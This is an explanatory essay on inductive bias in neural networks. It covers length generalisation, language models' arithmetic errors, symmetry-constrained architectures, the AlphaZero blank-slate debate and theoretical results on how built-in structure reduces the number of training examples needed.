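In their November 2026 preprint *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, He and Wu (2027) trace the failures on long strings to what a learner bases its decisions on. They use "coordinate" for a quantity that keeps taking new values as inputs grow, such as a position or a count. They use "coincidence" for whether two things are the same, which has only two possible answers at any length.

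They prove that for any learner whose answers depend on a coordinate, and any training length N, another learner behaves identically in every situation that arises in training but differs on some longer input. The second learner gives different answers only where the coordinate has a value that never occurs up to length N. This is Mitchell's argument for the need for bias, applied to length. But a learner that uses only the current symbol, a state with finitely many values and stored records of finitely many kinds can meet only finitely many situations. Training on strings up to some length therefore determines its rule for every length that its memory can hold.

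He and Wu built a network on this principle. Its controller is a recurrent network with 256 units that operates three "clocks". Each clock consists of five rings with 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 positions that turn together, so it returns to its starting point after 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 2,310 one-position moves. At every step, the network stores a record of 16 numbers and the clocks' current readings. The controller can turn a clock by up to two positions in either direction or reset it, but it receives only what 36 retrieval units return, not the clock readings themselves. Each retrieval unit finds the latest record made when a clock showed a particular reading.

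To reverse a string, the trained network moves a clock forward by one for each symbol it reads, then back by one for each symbol it outputs. At each step back, it retrieves the record it made when the clock was last at that position, which contains the symbol it needs. The network can encounter only combinations of a few symbols and states, all of which occur in strings two symbols long.

He and Wu trained the network on the fifteen tasks of Delétang and colleagues with strings of 1 to 40 symbols, three runs per task, and tested it on 32 random strings of every length from 41 to 500. It solved nine tasks, averaging at least 99.4 percent on each, with 100 percent on reversal and duplication and 99.4 percent on binary addition. Of the 30 runs that fitted the short strings, 27 stayed accurate on the long ones. Under the same conditions, 12 of 19 LSTM runs and none of 19 transformer runs did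 so.

The transformers that He and Wu trained reversed strings of 40 symbols perfectly but did no better than chance by length 50. The best published transformers do better, with a training method that draws random positions between 1 and 2,048. They reach 95 percent accuracy on reversal, 75 percent on duplication and 65 percent on binary addition, according to figures He and Wu quote.

The network scored 90 percent on following a path around a circle, because one of the three runs failed. It did little better than guessing on multiplication (54 percent), square roots (54), arithmetic with brackets (27) and solving equations (21), and it scored 59 percent on sorting. The older Tape-RNN did well on the path task and on arithmetic with brackets, so the new design is not better across the board. (The scoring also differs, since Delétang and colleagues reported the best run and He and Wu the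 average.)

The new design is distinctive in how far its rules extend beyond the training data. Because the controller never sees the clock readings, He and Wu could replace the rings after training without retraining the network. They trained networks to reverse strings of at most five symbols, then gave them rings of 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23 positions, which have 1,062,347 joint readings. These networks reversed a string of a million symbols without an error. With smaller rings, the network retrieves the wrong records once the string has more symbols than the clock has readings, as the theory predicts. For a clock with L readings, the predicted accuracy on a random binary string of n > L symbols is (L + ½(n − L))/n, which is 75 percent when n is twice L. The measured accuracies were within 0.27 percentage points of the formula on average.

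He and Wu then tested networks that broke their rule. When they let the retrieval units average over records from nearby readings, so that the results depended on distance, every network still fitted the short strings, but accuracy on the tasks that need memory fell to between 48 and 71 percent at length 500. When they gave the controller a count of the steps so far, the networks for reversal and duplication did not use it and stayed exact. The networks for modular arithmetic did use it, and scored 29 to 67 percent at length 500.

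This is a middle case between the weak claim and the strong one. The designers supplied the most important generalisation, that a rule should not depend on length, and the network learned the rule for each task from examples. A single design served nine tasks, so its bias was much less specific than one built for each problem. But the designer still has to provide enough memory of the right kind. Sorting five kinds of symbol in step with the input takes four clocks, one more than the network had, and networks with four did learn to sort exactly. Even the right memory may not be enough. One procedure for arithmetic with brackets needs only one clock, but training never produced it.

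### Long arithmetic in language models

Large language models are trained on a huge amount of arithmetic, mostly with short numbers. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models, among them GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add two numbers of equal length and write just the answer. They tried 100 random sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits. Without tools, every model became less accurate as the numbers grew, and most got a noticeable share of 20-digit sums wrong. The exact lengths in the models' training data are unknown, so these results are weaker evidence about extrapolation than the experiments with strings.

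Most of the errors were of two kinds. In one, the model shifted one number sideways before adding. These errors partly reflect how models split text into pieces. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three, and it was clearly more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. In the other kind, the model made a carrying mistake at a column that adds up to 9 or 10, just below or at the threshold for carrying. Bie and colleagues found that models get each such column wrong with about the same probability p, independently of the others, so a sum with n such columns has none of these errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In random numbers, about 19 percent of columns add up to 9 or 10. If p were 1 percent, a model would make no carrying errors in about 83 percent of 100-digit sums.

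GPT-5's accuracy in arithmetic depends heavily on whether it can write out its work. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that the model got 97.8 percent of a set of multiplications right when it reasoned at length, and 14.2 percent with minimal reasoning. For addition, the figures were 98.4 and 76.6 percent. Written steps act as an external memory, a little like the tape of a Tape-RNN, and let the model build a long calculation from short ones it has learned.

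Networks can also fail to store intermediate results on problems within the training range. UChicago News' *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes an experiment in which transformers with 2 to 12 layers were trained to multiply two four-digit numbers and got less than 1 percent right. To produce the later digits, a network has to remember partial results from earlier ones, but standard training converged on solutions that did not store them.

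Newer models are better at multiplication. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (January 2026) reported an error-free range of 126 for multiplication by GPT-5.2 and advised caution with numbers of three or more digits. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 answered all 35 questions correctly, up to the product of two nine-digit numbers. The test used only seven problems, five times each, and the hardest, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, is a favourite of puzzle books, so the models may have seen it before.

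Small models still fail at short multiplications when they have to answer directly. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small open models 16,991 multiplications of at most three digits by four, and the models got between 25 and 61 percent right. Gemma 4 E2B got 40 percent of two-digit products right but only 0.8 percent at three digits by four. Wrong answers were often close, and those of Qwen3.5-2B were off by 1.1 percent on average. A general preference for smooth functions gets the size of a product nearly right but does not give the exact digits.

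Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception in the addition experiment when it could run code. It usually wrote a short Python program to add the numbers, and its accuracy hardly fell as the numbers got longer. It made mistakes only when it did not use the tool or copied the result incorrectly. Programmers had already written the rule for adding numbers of any length into Python, so the model only had to learn when to use it.

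## What it means to build a generalisation in

When Gemini 2.5 Pro used Python to add numbers, the rule for addition was neither part of the network's architecture nor something the network had learned from examples. Counting what a learner starts with requires a more exact definition of "prewiring" than Geman and colleagues gave.

Prewiring means that a designer, or evolution, gives a learner an inductive bias before training begins. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat mentioned two places for this bias, the architecture and the data representation. It can also be built into the basis functions, the starting weights, the training rule, extra terms in the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) or the training examples. In any of these places, the bias can be hard, meaning that no number of contrary examples will override it, or soft, meaning that enough of them will.

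### Connections, inputs and basis functions

Weight sharing is the standard example of a hard bias. Training cannot undo it, and researchers generally count it as built in. Architecture can also introduce soft biases. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) lists skip connections, which pass a layer's input on unchanged alongside its output, as one of these. A network with skip connections can still represent complicated functions, but training tends to find simpler ones.

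The input representation can be just as restrictive. Suppose a molecule has atoms at (0, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 2). Shifting or turning the whole molecule changes these coordinates but not the distance between the atoms, which is 3. A network that receives only the distances between atoms is therefore invariant to shifts and turns, whatever its weights. It also gives the same output for a molecule and its mirror image, because the two have the same distances. This is harmless for predicting the energy of an isolated molecule, but not for predicting how a drug binds to a protein.

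Replacing the raw input makes the bias hard, because the network cannot recover what the designer left out, while adding to the input makes it soft. Xu and colleagues gave their network an extra quantity for gravity, but the network still received the masses and positions and could have ignored the addition. The elastic distance between digits is another example.

Basis functions are the functions that a learner combines to produce its output. If a designer allows only sine and cosine waves that repeat every 10 units, every function the learner can represent also repeats every 10 units, which is a hard bias. The Snake unit is a soft bias because it makes periodic functions available without ruling out others. Waves can also help when the pattern to be learned is not periodic. In *Learning Partial Equivariances from Data*, Romero and Lohit (2021) used small networks of sine units to generate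 the filters of image classifiers, and these classifiers were far more accurate than ones whose filters came from ReLU networks.

### Starting weights and training rules

A learner's starting weights and training rule determine which of the functions that fit the data it learns. Suppose it predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has a single example, with inputs (1, 2) and output 5. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits perfectly. The table shows where training with small steps ends.

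| Starting weights | Training rule | Final weights | Prediction for inputs (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Gradient descent | (1, 2) | 1 |
| (4, 0) | Gradient descent | (4.2, 0.4) | 4.2 |
| (0, 0) | Change only the weight that reduces the error fastest | (0, 2.5) | 0 |
| (0, 0) | Change both weights by the same amount | (1.67, 1.67) | 1.67 |

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so it reaches the solution closest to its starting point. Changing one weight at a time instead favours solutions that use few inputs. These biases are soft because data can override them. A second example with inputs (1, 0) would leave only one pair of weights that fits, so the starting point and the learning rule would no longer affect the result.

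*Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) calls the preference that comes from the training rule an implicit bias. This bias is in place before the data arrive, but engineers usually choose a training rule for its speed and reliability, without a particular task in mind, so it would be odd to say they had prewired an important generalisation of the task. They can choose starting weights more deliberately. Romero and Lohit's networks, for example, begin fully equivariant to rotation, and training then narrows the range of rotations where that fits the data better.

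### Penalties and extra examples

Wilson describes how to turn a convolutional layer's hard bias into a soft one. The designer starts with a fully connected layer and adds a penalty to the loss. The penalty grows with the size of each weight that a convolutional layer would lack, and with the difference between any two weights that it would share.

Take two weights that a convolutional layer would keep equal, and suppose the examples fit best when they are 1.0 and 1.4. If each of n examples adds an error of (w₁ − 1.0)² + (w₂ − 1.4)², and the penalty is λ(w₁ − w₂)², then training leaves a gap between the weights of

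0.4n / (n + 2λ)

With λ = 100, the gap is about 0.02 after 10 examples and 0.39 after 10,000. The layer behaves almost like a convolutional one when data are scarce and follows the data when they are plentiful.

Wilson reports that with a related method, residual pathway priors, networks with a soft bias towards rotation symmetry often did as well on molecules as networks with the exact symmetry. They did much better when the symmetry in the data was only approximate, or absent. A soft bias like this counts as prewiring because the designer builds in knowledge of the task before training, even though the architecture stays general.

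Data augmentation puts the same kind of knowledge into the training set. The designer adds transformed copies of the examples and keeps or adjusts their labels. The rules of Go do not change when the board is rotated or reflected, so a designer can make eight equivalent examples from one recorded position. The bias is soft, because the network learns the symmetry only approximately. In their tutorial *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026) point out that a symmetry built into the architecture holds exactly even for inputs unlike any in the training set, which augmentation cannot guarantee.

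Whether augmentation counts as prewiring depends on which part of the 1992 conclusion is being tested. Augmentation leaves the architecture no more specialised than before, so a success with it is evidence against the view that the bias has to be in the network. But the original examples did not show that a rotated board has the same value as an upright one; the designer knew this and supplied it. Augmentation therefore counts as building in a generalisation under the strong claim, which concerns who supplies the important generalisations.

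### Sixes and nines

A hard bias that is wrong for the task causes errors that no amount of data can fix. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat had noticed that a digit reader that ignores orientation cannot tell a 6 from a 9. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) works out the minimum error. An invariant network has to give the same answer for an input and all its transformed copies, so at best it gives the most common label among them and gets the rest wrong.

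If a printed 9 is exactly an upside-down 6, and all ten digits are equally common, a network that is invariant to half-turns misclassifies at least half of the 6s and 9s. These make up a fifth of the digits, so its error rate is at least 10 percent, which the 1992 paper would call statistical bias.

Wang and colleagues then trained a network that was invariant to quarter-turns and mirror reflections, and compared it with an ordinary convolutional network. The table gives the percentage of digits each network classified correctly.

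| Digits | Ordinary network | Invariant network |
|---|---|---|
| Printed, all | 96.6 | 92.5 |
| Printed 6 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| Printed 9 | 96.1 | 76.2 |
| Handwritten, all | 98.2 | 96.2 |
| Handwritten 2 | 98.6 | 91.8 |

The invariant network did slightly better than the theoretical limit on printed digits, probably because a 9 in some fonts is not quite an upside-down 6. Handwritten 6s and 9s are easier to tell apart, and the largest loss on handwritten digits was on the 2s, which look like 5s when reflected.

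The same symmetry can be right for one input and wrong for another. A 0 is still a 0 after a half-turn, so invariance is correct. An upside-down 4 is not a digit and never occurs in the data, a third case that Wang and colleagues call extrinsic. Its effect is harder to judge. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that extrinsic symmetry can improve performance, but in this one it did harm. In one task, a robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right, on a table whose two sides differed only in their shades of grey. A network with left–right symmetry built in succeeded in 71.5 percent of trials, compared with 99.5 percent for an ordinary one.

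Romero and Lohit tested a softer version, in which the network learns the useful range of rotations for each layer, on a similar puzzle. They rotated handwritten 6s by random angles and labelled them "6" if the rotation was at most 90 degrees either way and "9" otherwise. Their network scored 100 percent, while a fully rotation-equivariant network scored 50 percent, no better than guessing. With one set of networks, learning the range raised accuracy on the photographs of CIFAR-10 from 86.6 to 89.1 percent. It made practically no difference on digits rotated to every angle, where full symmetry is correct (99.2 percent in both cases).

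*RECON* (2025) describes another way to do this. It groups inputs by their rotation-invariant features and then estimates each group's usual orientation from the data, so 6s and 9s get different usual orientations.

### No learner starts blank

A transformer may look like a network with no built-in assumptions about its input, but it has at least one. If vᵢ is the list of numbers for piece i, attention computes

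new vᵢ = αᵢ₁v₁ + αᵢ₂v₂ + … + αᵢₙvₙ

In practice, the v's on the right are first multiplied by a learned matrix, the same one for every piece. Each weight αᵢⱼ depends only on the contents of pieces i and j. Shuffling the pieces therefore only reorders the terms of the sum, and every piece gets the same new list as before. This makes a transformer without position codes exactly equivariant to the order of its input, and no training can change this. It computes the same three lists for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". Designers add position codes to remove this symmetry.

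Some built-in biases are unintended. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a contribution to a debate on language models and linguistics, discusses a 2024 experiment with artificial variants of English that break the rules human languages seem to follow. Every variant was harder for the language models to learn than real English. The models' architecture does not prevent them from representing these variants, so the bias is soft. It was not built in deliberately, and it may be a general preference that happens to suit language.

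Every learner has some built-in bias, so an argument about prewiring has to be about how much bias a learner starts with and how specific that bias is to the task.

### AlphaZero as a test case

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented two programs that learned board games by playing against themselves. AlphaGo Zero learned Go, and AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Both combine a convolutional network with a tree search. Given a position, the network estimates how good each move is and who is likely to win. The search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations, and usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game, which improves the next search.

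DeepMind said that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate, and that AlphaGo Zero was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge" (DeepMind, 2017). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program whose evaluation function experts had refined for years.

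The psychologist Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, called the blank-slate claim overstated. Marcus treats cognition as a function of four variables, which are innate algorithms, innate formats for representing things, innate knowledge, and experience. For a blank slate, the first three would be close to zero. In DeepMind's programs, Marcus found several things that did not come from experience:

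- the rules of each game
- the structure of the board
- the tree search
- convolutional layers, suited to patterns that recur across the board
- in AlphaGo Zero, a procedure that exploits the symmetries of Go

DeepMind had published its own list in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues named the rules, a scoring system, the grid-shaped input and the symmetries of Go, including the symmetry between the two colours. They left out the tree search because it works for any game in which two players take turns and see the whole board, and they listed only what "would need to be replaced" for the program to learn another game of that kind.

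The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about what counts as built in. Marcus counts everything in place before learning, which for AlphaZero is a lot, while DeepMind counts only what is specific to one game, which is very little. AlphaZero used the same network architecture and almost the same settings for all three games, but people still had to design the input and output for each one. As *Learning to Play* (2026) describes, a chess move is an entry in an 8 × 8 × 73 array, and shogi needs an even larger encoding. Other encodings also worked, though they somewhat affected training efficiency.

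If DeepMind means that superhuman play does not require human knowledge of good moves, AlphaGo Zero's games prove it. DeepMind also trained the same architecture on records of human games, and the self-taught program beat that version within 24 hours of training. The AlphaGo Zero paper makes the broader claim that the approach works "even in the most challenging of domains". To support that claim, the same learner would have to succeed at other kinds of tasks, such as games with hidden information or tasks whose rules nobody can write down.

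Marcus argues that AlphaZero succeeded partly because of its built-in structure. Supporting this claim requires experiments showing that the program gets worse without that structure. Marcus had none, and relied on a comparison with an earlier DeepMind program for Atari video games, which had no tree search and was given no rules, only the screen, the score and the available moves. He assumed that this program would have failed at Go.

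DeepMind's measurements give some support for building in search. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185 with its search and 3,055 when its network played without it. This gap shows that the search helps during play, but not how strong a program could become if it had never trained with one. A newer network design from image recognition also added over 600 points, and merging two separate networks into one added about 600 more.

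Removing built-in structure did not always hurt performance. AlphaZero did not use the symmetries of Go in its training data or its search, yet it won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. The programs differed in other ways, so the match does not isolate the effect of the symmetries. DeepMind's MuZero, presented in 2019, kept the tree search but also did without the rules of the games. It learned to predict the consequences of its moves, matched AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go, and also learned to play Atari games.

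Chess is the best of the three games for testing the strong claim, because the built-in structure fits it badly. Silver and colleagues explain that convolution suits Go, whose rules are the same all over the board and depend on neighbouring points. In chess, a pawn may advance two squares only from its starting row, and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. AlphaZero still overtook Stockfish after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. Its designers built in a way of looking ahead that suits a whole class of games, and it learned what matters in chess from experience. Although this gave AlphaZero much more than a blank slate to start from, it was far less than a bias designed "for each particular problem".

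### How designers find the right bias

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat did not say how to identify the important generalisations. Designers now have a few methods, and the most reliable is to use known physics. Coordinates are a human convention, so a physical prediction cannot depend on which way the axes point. A designer therefore knows, before collecting any data, that if every force on a body turns by some angle, its acceleration turns by the same angle.

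Ordinary networks do not have this property. In an example from Lippmann and Hamprecht, a half-turn takes the point (1, 1) to (−1, −1), and a pair of ReLUs then outputs (0, 0). If the ReLUs come first, they leave (1, 1) unchanged, and the half-turn gives (−1, −1).

Even a designer who is certain of a symmetry still has to decide where to build it in, and each option has a drawback. Special layers make the symmetry exact, but they take more computation and are harder to train. Turning every input to a standard pose before it reaches an ordinary network is also exact, but a small change in the input can change the pose abruptly. If a nearly round object has one tiny dent that defines its "front", smoothing out the dent and making another on the far side barely changes the object but reverses its standard pose. Augmentation needs no special design, but it makes the symmetry only approximate.

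Physics offers little guidance on most perceptual tasks, so designers working on them often look to human thinking. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) proposes biases drawn from high-level human thought, such as a preference for representing the world as separate objects. Marcus similarly recommends starting from what psychologists know about the minds of adults and children. But people cannot directly observe how they recognise a face, so their intuitions about what matters may be wrong or may not help a machine.

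Marcus contrasts this with DeepMind's approach of building a working system and then removing as much of its built-in structure as possible. Each removal tests whether that piece was needed. Marcus objects that the minimum structure needed for board games may not be enough for anything else.

The remaining method, architecture search, automates the choice. A program proposes candidate networks, trains them, scores them on held-out examples and uses the scores to decide what to try next. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* already mentioned systems in 2018 that built architectures by learning how to edit them. A search can also decide whether to build in a particular symmetry. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the invariant network misread 7.5 percent of the printed digits and the ordinary one 3.4 percent. On 1,000 held-out digits, chance would typically shift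 that difference by about one percentage point, so comparing the two networks would almost always reject the wrong symmetry.

Goldblum and colleagues calculated that such a test can also choose among millions of candidates, but only if they include a good one. A search over convolutional networks of different sizes would never have found the range of rotations that Romero and Lohit's networks learned, because none of the candidates could express it. In 2018 Marcus knew of no systematic search for the kinds of built-in knowledge that help across a broad range of tasks.

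## How many examples a correct built-in bias saves

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat argued that well-chosen biases let a network learn from fewer examples, but they did not say how many fewer. A smaller experiment with digits, which led to the zip-code network they cited, gives an early idea of the size of the reduction. Theorists have since worked out, for some simple tasks, how much a particular constraint reduces the number of examples needed.

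### Five networks and 320 digits

LeCun (1989) trained several networks on the same images of digits and found that the architecture strongly affects how well a network generalises. The images came from 120 mouse drawings, 12 of each digit. Shifting each drawing horizontally to four positions gave 480 black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels, with 320 for training and 160 for testing.

| Network | Connections | Free weights | Test images correct |
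|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer | 2,570 | 2,570 | 80.0% |
| One hidden layer, fully connected | 3,214 | 3,214 | 87.0% |
| Two hidden layers, locally connected | 1,226 | 1,226 | 88.5% |
| Two hidden layers, weight sharing in the first | 2,266 | 1,132 | 94.0% |
| Two hidden layers, weight sharing in both | 5,194 | 1,060 | 98.4% |

All five networks fitted the training images perfectly, so they differed only in how they generalised. The last network's error was about an eighth of that of the fully connected network with a hidden layer. Local connections alone made little difference, and most of the gain came with weight sharing. The experiment was tiny, and the last two networks differed by only about seven mistakes. The data also suited weight sharing, because the shifted copies meant that a digit's position gave little information about which digit it was.

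LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, then used zip codes from the US Postal Service. Their network made errors on 1 percent of the digits after rejecting about 9 percent. In an earlier system, the designers had chosen the weights of the first few layers by hand. The new network learned all of its weights, but under heavy constraints, and LeCun and colleagues called its architecture "specifically designed for the task". Its local connections and weight sharing don't support the strong claim, though, because they contain no information about the shapes of digits. They build in the assumption that small patterns matter and can appear anywhere, which holds for most pictures.

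These experiments compare accuracy at one training set size. Finding out how many examples a bias saves also requires knowing how many a network needs without it.

### Why rotating the inputs makes no difference

A convolutional network is a fully connected network with constraints on its weights, so a wide enough fully connected network can represent any function the convolutional one can. A proof that the convolutional network needs fewer examples therefore has to take the training method into account. In *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) found a way to do this without following the training in detail.

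The argument uses rotations of the space of possible images, not of the picture on the page. An image of 256 pixels is a point in a space of 256 dimensions. Rotating that space replaces each pixel value with a weighted sum of all of them and preserves all lengths and angles. With two pixels, a rotation by 45 degrees turns the values (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71). A photograph rotated in this way usually looks like static.

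Let R be such a rotation. One fully connected network trains on the inputs x₁, …, xₙ, and a unit in its first layer starts with weights w. A second trains on the rotated inputs Rx₁, …, Rxₙ with the same labels, and the matching unit starts with weights Rw.

1. Rotation preserves products, so (Rw)·(Rx) = w·x. Matching units receive the same sums, all later layers compute the same values, and both networks make the same errors.
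2. Gradient descent changes w by a combination of the training inputs, c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ. The coefficients depend only on the values and errors from step 1, so they are the same for both networks. The change in the second network is c₁Rx₁ + … + cₙRxₙ, the rotated version of the change in the first.
3. The second network's first-layer weights therefore remain the rotated version of the first network's weights after every update. Its output for Rx always equals the first network's output for x.

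Designers usually draw the starting weights from a bell-shaped distribution that favours no direction, so Rw is as likely a starting point as w. So on average, a fully connected network learns the rotated task exactly as well as the original from the same number of examples. This is true at any depth and width, and with momentum or a penalty on the squared weights.

A network that can learn every rotated version of a task needs more examples, even if we never use it to classify rotated photographs. If n examples are enough for one version, they must be enough for every other version, so the examples have to contain enough information to identify the right one.

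Li and colleagues illustrate this with a simple task in which every image is grey (0) except for one pixel, which is white (+1) or black (−1), and the label is that pixel's colour. Because rotations make no difference to the network, its prediction for a new image depends only on the products of that image with the training images. If no training image had its odd pixel in the same place, all these products are zero for both colours, and the network can only guess. With fewer than d/2 examples of d-pixel images, this happens for at least half of all new images, so at least a quarter of the predictions are wrong. For 256-pixel images, the network therefore needs at least 128 examples to get below that error. A network that applies one shared weight to every pixel and adds up the results needs only one example.

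### A gap of order d²

The gap is larger when the label depends on products of inputs. In the main theorem of Li and colleagues, each input consists of 2d normally distributed numbers, and the label tells whether the first half has the larger sum of squares:

x₁² + … + x_d² > x_{d+1}² + … + x_{2d}²

Since a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b), a suitable rotation turns this into the question of whether u₁v₁ + … + u_dv_d is positive, where the u's and v's are the new coordinates. Rotating only the v's gives a different task for every rotation in d dimensions, and such a rotation has d(d − 1)/2 independent angles. Each yes-or-no label gives at most one bit, so determining the angles to a given accuracy takes a number of examples proportional to d². For 256 inputs, d is 128 and there are 8,128 angles.

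A two-layer convolutional network needs a constant number of examples, whatever d is. It already adds up the squares within each half, so it has only a few weights left to learn. This network fits the task unusually well, but Li and colleagues also trained ordinary convolutional networks, which consistently did better than fully connected ones on random inputs and on CIFAR-10 photographs, with labels indicating which of two colour channels was stronger.

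The theorem does not cover every way of training a fully connected network. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, adjusts the step size of each weight separately, so rotating the inputs changes its results, but shuffling them does not. The same is true of penalties that favour using few inputs, which fits the earlier example with ten relevant features among 1,000.

Li and colleagues proved a gap of order d on a simple task. Each image is a row of d pixels, all black except two white ones, and the learner must say whether the white pixels are adjacent or separated by one pixel. Any learner that is unaffected by shuffling the pixels needs at least d/10 examples to get three quarters of the answers right. A convolutional network needs at most log₂(1/δ) + 2 examples to be perfect with probability 1 − δ. For 256 pixels and 95 percent probability, the bounds are at least 26 examples and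 at most 7, so the proven gap is modest for small images and grows with their size.

### What locality saves and what weight sharing saves

Unlike these tasks, the one in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (Lahoti, Karp and colleagues, 2024) separates the benefit of local connections from that of weight sharing. An image consists of k patches with d numbers each. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed pattern or its negative, and the label indicates which. Random noise covers the whole image. The learner is given neither the pattern nor its location.

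Lahoti and colleagues proved lower bounds on the number of examples that fully connected and locally connected networks need when trained by any method unaffected by the relevant rotations. They proved upper bounds for locally connected and convolutional networks trained by a version of gradient descent. The table leaves out the noise level, constants and logarithmic factors.

| Network | Examples needed | k = 10, d = 25 | k = 100, d = 25 |
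|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | at least k²d | 2,500 | 250,000 |
| Locally connected | at least kd, at most k(k + d) | 250 to 350 | 2,500 to 12,500 |
| Convolutional | at most k + d | 35 | 125 |

An image with ten patches of 25 numbers has 250 numbers, and a given patch contains the pattern in only a tenth of the examples. For a fully connected network, the pattern in patch 1 and the pattern in patch 2 are unrelated directions in a space of 250 dimensions. Finding one such direction under noise takes a number of examples proportional to the dimension. The network has to do this ten times, each time with a tenth of the data, so it needs about 10 × 250 = 2,500 examples.

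In a locally connected network, each unit sees only its own patch, so the network has to find ten directions in 25 dimensions. Locality reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of k, because the network no longer has to learn which inputs belong together. But what it learns about the pattern in one patch does not help it in the others. Weight sharing removes a second factor of k, because every example then helps to determine the same 25 numbers. The remaining factor of d comes from learning the pattern itself. Lahoti and colleagues would have expected the convolutional network to need d examples instead of k + d, and they attribute the extra k to their analysis of gradient descent.

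These results support the 1992 argument only in part. A fully connected network needs about 70 times as many examples as a convolutional one in the smaller task and 2,000 times as many in the larger, a difference that can decide whether a project is feasible. But it still needs far fewer examples than it would take to cover a space of 250 dimensions, because the task is simple even for a learner with the wrong bias. The convolutional bias is also quite general. It includes the assumption that one pattern can appear in any patch, but the network learns the pattern itself from the data.

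The task is much simpler than vision. Each image contains one pattern of fixed shape and size, which always fits exactly into one of the architecture's patches. Lahoti and colleagues suggest extending the task to images with several patterns.

Locality can save computation as well as examples. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020), in *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, studied inputs of +1 or −1 with labels that depend on k neighbouring inputs at a fixed position. The hard case is a label equal to the product of those k inputs. With 256 inputs and k = 8, there are about 4 × 10¹⁴ sets of eight inputs, but only 249 runs of eight neighbours. A fully connected network starts with no preference among those sets, so, as with the earlier product of three hidden inputs, training makes no progress unless the network is enormous. Convolutional and locally connected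 networks both learn such labels in a reasonable time, so weight sharing is not needed here.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz also compared convolutional and fully connected networks of many sizes on CIFAR-10. The convolutional networks were more accurate at every number of weights, so having fewer weights cannot explain their advantage.

### Why a symmetry can multiply the data

In the task with ten patches, weight sharing reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of seven to ten, which is close to the number of places where the pattern could appear. A general result about symmetries predicts this kind of saving. A finite group is a finite set of transformations that includes the inverse of each transformation and the result of doing any two in a row. The four quarter-turns of a square picture form a group of size 4, and adding mirror reflections makes it 8. If a group's transformations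 never change the right answer, a learner with this invariance built in can learn as if it had up to |G| times as many examples, where |G| is the size of the group.

Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, proved this for kernel regression. That method predicts a weighted sum of the similarities between the new input and each training input. To build in the invariance, they average each similarity over all transformed copies of one of the two inputs. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, extended the result to a much wider range of input spaces. For a finite group, the squared error shrinks in proportion to

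(σ² / (|G|·n))^(2s/(2s + d))

where σ² is the noise variance, n the number of examples, s the number of derivatives of the target and d the dimension of the input space. This is Stone's rate with |G|·n examples instead of n. Tahmasebi and Jegelka also proved that no method can improve on it in the worst case, apart from constant factors.

Polynomials show where the factor comes from. Suppose the target depends on three numbers x, y and z but not on their order. The six possible rearrangements form a group. A general polynomial of degree 2 has six terms of that degree (x², y², z², xy, xz and yz), each with its own coefficient. If order doesn't matter, only two of these coefficients are left to learn, one for x² + y² + z² and one for xy + xz + yz. For terms of degree 10, the number of coefficients drops from 66 to 14, and for terms of degree 100, from 5,151 to 884. The reduction grows from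 a factor of 3 at degree 2 to 4.7 at degree 10 and 5.8 at degree 100, and approaches 6, the size of the group.

The full factor therefore appears only for the complicated parts of a function, which take a large training set to estimate. How soon it appears depends on the group. For shifts of a row of d values, Bietti and colleagues found that the gain approaches d quickly. For all rearrangements, it could in principle reach d!, the number of ways to order d values, but approaches this limit very slowly. In one simulation, they divided 12 inputs into blocks and let the values rotate within each block. Six blocks of two give a group of 64 rearrangements, and two blocks of six give a group of 36. The gain from the group of 64 needed more examples to appear.

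The theorems also assume that the target is exactly invariant. Bietti and colleagues assume that inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, so that an input and its transformed copies are equally likely. Tahmasebi and Jegelka also assume an even spread but state that their results hold without it. Both sets of results are about kernel regression, which describes neural networks only in special cases.

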